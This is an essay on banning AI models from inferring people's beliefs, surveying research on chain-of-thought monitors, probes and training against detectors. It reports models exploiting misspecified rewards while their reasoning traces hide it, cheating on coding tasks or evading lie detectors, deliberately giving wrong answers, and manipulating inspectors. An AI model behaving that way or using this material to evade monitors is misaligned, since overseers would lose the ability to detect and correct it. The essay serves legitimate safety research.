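Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied models whose reward contradicted their instructions, without any reward on the reasoning trace. They told models to stay within a word limit but rewarded them for exceeding it. They asked for fair comparisons of two equally good texts but rewarded models for preferring the one written by Google's Gemini. They asked for correct code but rewarded solutions that passed only some of the tests. They also trained control models on rewards that matched the instructions.

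The models trained on the wrong rewards exploited them in 87% of responses on average, compared with 5% for the controls. A monitor flagged only 18% of these cases, because the reasoning traces mostly followed the prompt even when the outputs followed the reward. For example, a model might reason about keeping to the word limit and then write three times as much. In the comparison task, the traces rarely mentioned which company's model had written each text. Monitorability was still low when Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, so the problem didn't depend on the prompt directly contradicting the reward.

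Something similar could happen with mind-modelling. Developers might tell a model to teach fractions but reward it for how much pupils enjoy the lesson. The model's reasoning trace could be entirely about fractions while its answers took advantage of each pupil's wish for praise. If the developers had banned mind-modelling, they would see none in the trace and might conclude that the ban had worked.

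Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to find out what the reward actually favours and teach the model to write it down. After a first training run, a language model compares responses that earned different rewards and proposes descriptions of what the reward favours. The researchers keep the description that most raises an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. They then train again from the start, with the description in half of the prompts, and teach the model to produce the resulting traces without seeing the description. The monitor then flagged 85% of exploitative responses, up from 18%. False alarms also increased, most among the control models in the comparison task.

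The tutor might write that a pupil who feels clever gives higher ratings. An external ban would penalise a trace for containing that sentence, even though it is the one that would alert the developers.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a direct reward for openness. The researchers add something to the prompt to influence the model's answer. The model gets 4 points if its answer follows the influence and its trace cites it as a reason. It loses 2 points if only the answer or only the trace reflects the influence, and gets 0 if neither does. A version for mind-modelling would reward the café's negotiator for admitting that it had used the supplier's belief. But because the admission gets 4 points and ignoring the belief gets none, training would make mind-modelling more visible and probably more common. Developers who want less mind-modelling therefore can't simply adopt this reward.

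### Grading traces by accident

Companies can train on traces without intending to. OpenAI has a policy against grading them directly during reinforcement learning, but in May 2026 it disclosed that a new automated check had found violations affecting several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. In some training runs, the models that graded responses also had access to the traces. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

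The AI safety organisation Redwood Research saw an early draft of the disclosure and assessed it in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI's main evidence was that access to the traces had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the monitorability score Guan, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability* stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, again with no effect on that score, but didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

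Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern about releasing the models. The reviewer still estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had taught the models to stop mentioning something alarming, such as a goal of gaining power.

The review explains how the tests could miss this. Suppose 0.1% of the graded traces mentioned such a goal, and the grader gave only those responses a lower score. The affected graders saw 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts, so about 15 attempts per million would get the lower score. The model might learn to leave out that kind of remark without otherwise changing its reasoning, and the overall monitorability score would stay the same. OpenAI's other experiments showed that similar amounts of grading didn't noticeably change several features of traces, but the effect on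 rare admissions may be different. Outsiders can't easily judge how much training would be enough to teach the model this omission, because the total amount is a commercial secret.

Training could remove written plans to influence people just as easily. If very few traces contain such plans, a grader that marks them down slightly could eliminate them without affecting the model's average score.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the traces in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected two earlier models. A separate error had exposed traces in less than 0.01% of episodes for one of those models. Redwood Research suggests checking 100 random examples of what the graders receive. This has a more than 99.9%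 chance ($1 - 0.92^{100}$) of finding at least one faulty episode if 8% are faulty, but only about a 1% chance if 0.01% are. Another check is to alter only the trace in a response and see whether the reward changes.

Both Redwood Research articles warn that training on outputs can affect traces even when the traces are never graded, partly because models don't sharply separate the two. If developers penalised mind-modelling in messages and tool calls but left traces alone so that a monitor could read them, models could still learn to avoid mentioning beliefs in their traces.

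### Should developers ever train against a monitor?

Opponents of training against a monitor argue that it destroys the monitor's value as a warning. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or the tools they use to inspect that method.

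Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of models, disputes that there is a clear line. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports his argument that all training towards good behaviour rewards some imperfect measure of it, and that only experiments can show which measures fail under training pressure. Bronson Schoen replies that developers need at least one detector they don't train on. If they train only on outputs, they can still check the reasoning traces, but if they train on every signal, nothing is left to reveal a problem. He also expects companies to adopt a useful method first and leave others to prove that it causes obfuscation.

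The essay collects several results that favour the more permissive side. In one, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide flaws in code while evading a monitor. The model got around a monitor that read only its outputs and, separately, one that also read its reasoning, but it couldn't use its reasoning to do better against both together.

The research organisation FAR trained models against lie detectors that read the models' activations. Models learned to evade detectors that caught fewer than about 70% of lies, and lied more than 85% of the time. They lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, or when training kept the model close to its honest original.

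These thresholds may not apply to trace monitors, but they are discouraging for a ban on mind-modelling. Duzan and Cooper Stickland's monitor caught only about half of the hidden influences on models' choices, even when the models had to reason about them in writing. Adding a second monitor on outputs would help less than it does with code, because a message to Noor may look the same whether or not the model considered what she believes.

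Matt MacDermott suggests using a detector to choose between finished models. Suppose only 10 of 100 training methods would produce a well-behaved model, and 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones would pass the detector. Nine good models and nine bad ones would pass, so half of the models that passed would be good. If developers instead trained every model to pass, and the detector was easy to get around, about 10% would still be good. The advantage of selection would shrink if developers repeated it many times, because they would be selecting for models that evade the detector.

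*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours using some detectors in training and reserving others for evaluation. It is much less supportive of simply penalising whatever a detector catches, which it considers more likely to produce hidden misbehaviour than real improvement. An external ban enforced by deducting points for mind-modelling would be that kind of penalty. The case for it is strongest on tasks where the model gains little by hiding anything, such as designing the cup coating.

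### What would disclosure tell outsiders?

Outsiders need to know whether training penalised written mind-modelling to interpret what a company reports. A finding that only 2% of a model's traces contain mind-modelling is some evidence of restraint if nobody trained the model on that measure, but if training penalised it, the low figure may show only that the penalty changed the wording.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, rate 21 things that companies could report, from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria. Disclosing training pressure on traces gets full marks for informativeness, because such pressure is the best-documented cause of obfuscation. It gets the lowest mark for whether outsiders could verify it, and only 12 out of 25 overall, partly because companies regard the details of their training as highly sensitive. A company's statement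 that it hadn't trained against mind-modelling would be useful, but outsiders would have to trust it.

Davies and Bearman recommend five disclosures that are easier to check or report. They want companies to give qualified outsiders access to raw traces and relevant design details. They also want companies to report how readable the traces are, how faithfully they reflect the model's reasoning, how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor, and how much better the monitor performs when it reads traces as well as actions. A company could test faithfulness before and after the later stages of training to show whether training had damaged the traces, without revealing its training methods. A company using an external ban could likewise report how well a monitor detected the model's use of people's beliefs before and after the penalty, on tasks already known to require them.

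Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each fully disclosed only what the monitor gains from the traces, and partly disclosed the other four items. Disclosure also doesn't oblige a company to act on what it finds. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite reporting that it was less monitorable. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that concern for reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

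## What would a ban on both internal and written mind-modelling require?

A combined ban would have to stop a model from working out what Noor believes in its activations, in its reasoning trace, and through anything outside it. Nobody appears to have built one. Going by the experiments on suppression, tools and monitors, it would need at least five things:

1. one definition of mind-modelling, with one list of exceptions, for both the network and its text
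2. an internal ban that stays active while the model reads its own writing
3. limits on tools, stored notes and messages to other models, with full logs
4. some detectors that developers never use in training
5. tests of behaviour on tasks that a model can't solve without mind-modelling.

### One list of exceptions

A total ban would leave the AI unable to follow requests, since even "the customer wants oat milk" describes what someone wants. Engineers therefore need a list of permitted models of people. According to Arbital, detection must be reliable and the permitted models must clearly not be conscious. Arbital also suggests an exception for the AI's own programmers, some of whose intentions the AI could model in more detail, but not well enough to manipulate them.

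For an assistant in Noor's café, the list might allow requests in the customer's own words, statements people have made about their own beliefs, and fixed rules about customers, such as "most people leave after waiting ten minutes". It would exclude any belief the model infers about a particular person. On the four-class scale for trace monitors, the allowed classes would end with restated requests.

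If the internal and written bans used different lists of what counts as mind-modelling, the modelling would tend to move to wherever the rules were looser. Suppose the trace monitor forbids "last contents Noor saw: oat milk", but the internal ban treats the same information as an ordinary record of events. The model can then keep the record in its activations, where the trace monitor can't read it. If the rules for text are looser, the model can write the record down instead. Engineers could check for such gaps by testing both bans on the same labelled examples.

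Current methods may be too crude to enforce the list inside the network. Steele and colleagues found that models store stated beliefs and derived beliefs in largely the same place. An internal ban on the belief the assistant infers Noor holds would therefore probably also block the belief she stated in a message, which the list allows. Engineers might have to use ordinary software to display her message without having the model interpret it.

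People couldn't apply the list by hand either. Arbital describes a hypothetical agent that tries to set up a new area of human-modelling once per second, while a person checks each attempt. At 30 seconds per check, one day's attempts would fill 90 eight-hour shifts. Automated detectors would have to do nearly all of the checking, and they make mistakes.

### Keeping the internal ban active

An internal ban can limit what a model does with its own notes only if the ban is still active when the model reads them. Tool results and notes from earlier conversations also enter the network as text, so the ban has to cover those too.

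A detector that works at one point in the text may be useless at another. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained models on coding problems with a penalty from a linear probe. The probe distinguished cheating from honest solutions moderately well when it read activations at the end of the code. But during training it read them slightly later, after software had added a fixed question and answer, and its score there was almost zero from the first recorded step. In all three runs, the model ended up cheating on more than 95% of its attempts.

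Engineers would therefore need to test an internal ban separately on stories, reasoning traces, tool results and answers. One way is to insert either "Noor thinks it's oat milk" or the plain record "last contents Noor saw: oat milk" in each of these places and ask the model what Noor will do next. If the model can use the inserted text to answer, the ban isn't working there.

A combined ban is probably weakest against the plain record, because the internal bans that would block it also damage ordinary reading. The ban therefore has to rely mostly on the trace monitor to catch the plain record.

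### Limiting tools, notes and helpers

Engineers would have to record what happens inside each tool and also restrict which tools the model can use, since a general-purpose programming language would let it write its own program for tracking beliefs. They could allow only approved tools, such as a calculator for how fast a paper cup loses heat, which would follow Yudkowsky's advice to approve good strategies instead of listing bad ones. This would seriously limit a coding agent, which has to write and run many kinds of programs.

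Each stored note must record its author, its date and the evidence behind it. When the ban begins, engineers must also check or delete existing notes. Otherwise a profile the assistant wrote last month would still give it inferences it is no longer allowed to make.

The ban must also cover any other model the assistant can consult, or the messages between them must have a fixed format. If the assistant can request only stock levels, prices and opening hours, another model can't easily reply with advice on how to handle Noor.

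The assistant might also get around the ban by asking a person. If it asked a coworker what Noor thinks is in the pitcher, the coworker would do the mind-modelling, so the ban should treat this like a question to an unrestricted model. Asking Noor herself would be allowed, because she would be reporting her own belief.

### How much can two detectors miss?

Suppose a probe on the activations misses 20% of forbidden mind-modelling and a trace monitor misses 30%. If the system raises an alarm whenever either detector does, a case escapes only when both miss it. If their errors are independent, this happens in 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of cases. If not, the share that escapes could be anything from 0%, if the detectors never miss the same case, to 20%, if the trace monitor misses every case that the probe misses.

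If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the miss rates and $\phi$ is the correlation between the misses, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \phi\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

A realistic value of $\phi$ may be well above zero. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, and together they provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

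| Relation between the misses | Share of cases that escape both |
|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0% |
| They are independent | 6% |
| They have the correlation that Kohli found | 13% |
| The trace monitor misses everything that the probe misses | 20% |

Kohli's models were all reading text and doing the same job, so a probe and a trace monitor might have less in common.

The false-alarm rate is easier to predict than the share of missed cases. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of innocent traces, the pair flags $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$ of them when the errors are independent, and 10%, the maximum, when the errors never coincide. An engineer who wrongly assumes independence will underestimate the false-alarm rate by at most a quarter of a percentage point, but could underestimate the share of missed cases by a factor of more than three.

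The extra false alarms are a problem when forbidden content is rare. If 1% of traces contain it, only about one alarm in eleven is correct, even if the detectors' errors are independent. Raising an alarm only when both detectors flag a trace would cut the false alarm rate to 0.25%, but it would miss 44% of the forbidden cases.

Engineers should therefore look for detectors that make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so a second good trace monitor from the same company may add little. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of defences against prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards, found that adding a probe to a text classifier helped more than adding another text classifier, and that the probe's predictions complemented the classifier's.

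That favours using a probe together with a trace monitor, though probes aren't always useful. In direct comparisons described in *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes matched or outperformed text monitors on many tasks, but methods that read activations did not improve an AI agent's performance at auditing other models.

### What training does to the detectors

Using both detectors in training can make their misses coincide. If the probe misses 20 of 100 cases of forbidden mind-modelling, the trace monitor misses 30, and their errors are independent, both miss 6. If developers penalise whatever either detector flags, only those 6 cases escape a penalty, so training favours the kind of reasoning that both detectors miss.

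Suppose the reasoning that both detectors miss becomes ten times as common while the rest stays the same. There are now 154 cases, and both detectors miss 60 of them, or 39%. This exceeds the earlier maximum of 20% because that figure assumed the original miss rates, whereas each detector now misses about half of all cases. If developers instead penalise only what the probe flags, and the 20 cases it misses grow to 200, the trace monitor still misses 30% of all cases.

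| What developers penalise | Probe misses | Trace monitor misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| What the probe flags | 71% | 30% | 21% |
| What either detector flags | 48% | 55% | 39% |

The factor of ten is only an illustration. The direction of the change matters more, and Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a similar effect for judges whose scores a system averages. Mistakes peculiar to one judge partly cancel out in the average. Mistakes that all the judges share don't, so choosing high-scoring responses tends to select for them. If a system picks the best-scoring of $K$ candidates, the judges' shared and leftover errors inflate the winner's score, on average, by at most

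$$\sqrt{2v\log K},$$

where $v$ limits the spread of the averaged error. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises this limit by about 73%.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared mistake. If every judge overrates a response by two points, the scores look the same as if the response were two points better. Likewise, when a probe and a trace monitor both find nothing, their agreement can't rule out a shared blind spot.

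### Keeping some detectors in reserve

Even a detector that developers never train against can get worse. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a study from Aether Research, trained the small model Qwen3-8B on coding problems that rewarded cheating and penalised the model when a chosen detector flagged its work as suspicious. Training against a probe made all the text monitors worse at telling cheating from honest solutions, and training against a weak text monitor made the probes worse. But training against a strong monitor seemed to improve most of the other detectors.

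In one run, a strong monitor that played no part in training got worse because it began giving honest solutions higher suspicion scores. At first, it scored a cheating solution as more suspicious than an honest one 99.6% of the time, but by the end it did so only 81% of the time. The study used one model, one kind of task and few runs, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere. But it shows that developers need evidence that a detector kept out of training still works. They could check it several times during training, but if they keep changing the training until the detector stops flagging problems, they are indirectly training against it.

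*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review of this research, argues that probes are easier to hold in reserve than trace monitors. Developers can train against one probe and keep others that use different layers and examples, or fit a new one afterwards. If training moves a computation from the trace into the activations, no trace monitor can find it.

The review also describes experiments by Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues in which general-purpose deception probes lost most of their accuracy during ordinary training, even though nobody had penalised the model for triggering them. A new probe trained on examples of cheating at the same task still detected the cheating perfectly. Engineers enforcing a ban on mind-modelling would need to fit new probes, using new stories about people like Noor, after each stage of training.

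*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) trains a small model against one set of probes and checks whether independently trained probes remain accurate. Researchers could run the same test on belief representations.

This suggests that a combined ban should use the trace monitor only to stop or retry a response, without letting it affect the reward. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) warns that a model penalised for reasoning about particular topics may find other ways to discuss them. Rewarding informative traces, by contrast, may make detectors more accurate. Anwar and colleagues found that such training helped both trace monitors and probes predict unsafe behaviour in models whose traces had not degraded.

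Keeping a detector out of training also takes reliable engineering. After accidentally exposing reasoning traces to its graders, OpenAI wrote in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it was working on better internal processes.

### Testing what the model can do

Detectors can share blind spots, so engineers also need to test the model's behaviour. Zhou and Tao found that a near-zero monitor score doesn't show that behaviour is under control.

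Noor's story gives a simple test. A model with no access to her belief might always report what is really in the pitcher, and so be right when she sees the swap and wrong when she doesn't. If it guesses at random between the two kinds of milk, it will get both versions right 25% of the time. A model that gets both right much more often than that is tracking her belief somehow, whatever the detectors show. Engineers should also ask about outdated photographs, to check that the model hasn't lost the ability to follow a story.

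A low score on the belief questions is harder to interpret, because a model may be able to answer them correctly but not do so. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, gave wrong answers on purpose when OpenAI told it to. To test for this, engineers could briefly train a copy of the model to answer such questions correctly while the ban remains active. If the copy's accuracy recovered quickly, the ban had probably left the ability largely intact or easy to restore.

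Influence needs a different test because it has no single correct answer. Suppose the café's assistant negotiates with a supplier in two versions of a scenario that differ only in whether the supplier wrongly believes that a rival has offered a lower price. Over many runs, an assistant that isn't using the supplier's belief should make the same average offer in both. Engineers would also need versions with an irrelevant change of similar length, since any change in the prompt might affect the offers a little.

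*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers can't currently test whether a detector works on strategic deception, and that they would need this evidence to justify relying on one for decisions with serious downsides. Detectors of mind-modelling are easier to test in one way, because researchers can write any number of false-belief questions with known answers. But success on these questions wouldn't show that a detector could recognise a plan to manipulate a programmer.

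### Removing the reason to model people

As long as predicting people earns a model more reward, a penalty for mind-modelling conflicts with the rest of its training. Developers could instead try to remove that incentive.

Developers could start by choosing tasks with rewards that don't depend on anyone's reactions. A model designing a coating for paper cups gains little from thinking about people if instruments measure how well the coating resists heat and water, but if people rate the coating, it gains from learning what impresses them. Even a task scored by instruments would contain some information about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay on the risks of AI systems that model people, Kumar and Garrabrant note that abstract puzzles still contain information about whoever designed them.

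Developers could also use training data that contains less about people. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a software-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. This is hard to apply to language models, because people wrote most of their training data. Removing stories and conversations might help, but even a chemistry textbook reflects what its author thought readers would understand.

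Developers could also have the system ask users what they want instead of inferring it. In the cup example, users could enter the temperature of their drinks on a form. The form should be the same for every user, because a model that chooses its own questions has to work out what each user has probably left out.

Asking users what they want takes up their time and works only if they know. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that explicit descriptions of a task usually leave out things people care about, which is one reason researchers want AI systems to work out more of the task themselves.

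These measures don't depend on a detector. If mind-modelling brought no advantage, training would put little pressure on a model to develop the kinds that detectors miss. But a language model trained on ordinary text could still predict Noor if a later task required it. Removing the incentive therefore makes a ban easier to maintain, but a ban is still needed where the ability itself is dangerous.

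### Is the loss of usefulness worth it?

In a 2019 essay, Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for more research on safe AI that doesn't rely on "human models", meaning models of what people prefer, approve of or do. Their main reason was that human models make it harder to check a system's work independently.

They give the example of an AI that designs a city's transport network. If the AI knows nothing about what persuades people, inspectors' approval is decent evidence that the design is good. If it has learned what inspectors approve of, the design may look good for that reason alone, just as a student who has studied past exam papers may score well without knowing the subject.

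An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 20% of the AI's designs are good, and 90% of the good ones pass inspection. If 10% of the bad designs also pass, 69% of the designs that pass are good. If the AI's knowledge of the inspectors raises the share of bad designs that pass to 60%, only 27% of the designs that pass are good.

The same reasoning applies to the monitors that enforce a ban. A model that can't predict what a monitor will find suspicious is less able to tailor its trace to that monitor. Training can still produce this tailoring by trial and error. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that developers who keep rejecting and repairing systems that fail an inspection may likewise eventually select one that fools it, but consider this pressure weaker than the pressure on a system that has a model of its inspectors.

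Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that mistakes in building an AI would be worse if it knew a lot about people. If a programming error reversed its goal, an AI that cared about solving puzzles would probably do less harm than one that cared about human preferences. Models of people would also help a faulty system manipulate them or find weaknesses in their security. Kumar and Garrabrant also mention mindcrime, and what they consider a small risk that an accurate model of a person might start to act like an agent itself.

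The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who discussed the essay with Garrabrant in 2021, replied that a system learns about humans from human oversight. When people judge an AI's reasoning steps as well as its results, their feedback contains information about how people think. Avoiding human models could therefore mean giving up oversight that would make the system much safer. Shah was fairly optimistic about such oversight and thought it far more likely to succeed than a plan to avoid human models.

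Garrabrant answered that it may be much easier to check that a system isn't thinking about people at all than to check that it is thinking about them without trying to manipulate them. This is the best argument for a broad ban, but the exceptions weaken it, because each one allows some thinking about people that engineers then have to judge harmless or not.

Shah's objection affects some systems more than others. He guessed, with numbers he admitted were made up, that feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten but add only 1% to a system for sales or marketing. The conflict between oversight and a ban is therefore greatest for technical systems, which a ban would otherwise harm least. The objection also affects how developers should enforce the ban, because training on a monitor's verdicts teaches the model what its overseers object to, while blocking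 a response without training on it doesn't.

Christiano was more dismissive in his Arbital comment on the behaviourist genie. He thought that people would accept such a loss of usefulness only if a very well-coordinated group or world imposed it, and only after all reasonable ways of controlling AI had failed. The loss could be large, as it was for the coding agent that had to work without a model of the user. A company that gave up this ability while its competitors kept it would probably lose customers to them.

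The commenter also doubts that the ban would make AI much safer. If a system seems under control but becomes dangerous once it starts thinking about people, they argue, it has a deep flaw that will probably cause trouble in another way. This is a good reason not to make a ban the main defence, and Yudkowsky didn't propose that. As an extra precaution, a ban could still limit the damage from a flaw nobody had found, as Kumar and Garrabrant argue about programming errors.

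A combined ban therefore seems most reasonable for a system with a narrow technical job, such as designing cup coatings. Instruments can grade its work, a form can collect the requirements, and it needs only a few tools. Even if the ban fails, the system has little reason to think about Noor. For a general assistant, the ban would remove much of what users want, and engineers would have to rely on detectors that may miss a large share of cases. Even Shah, who preferred to put more effort into oversight, thought it worthwhile to steer AI towards work such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.
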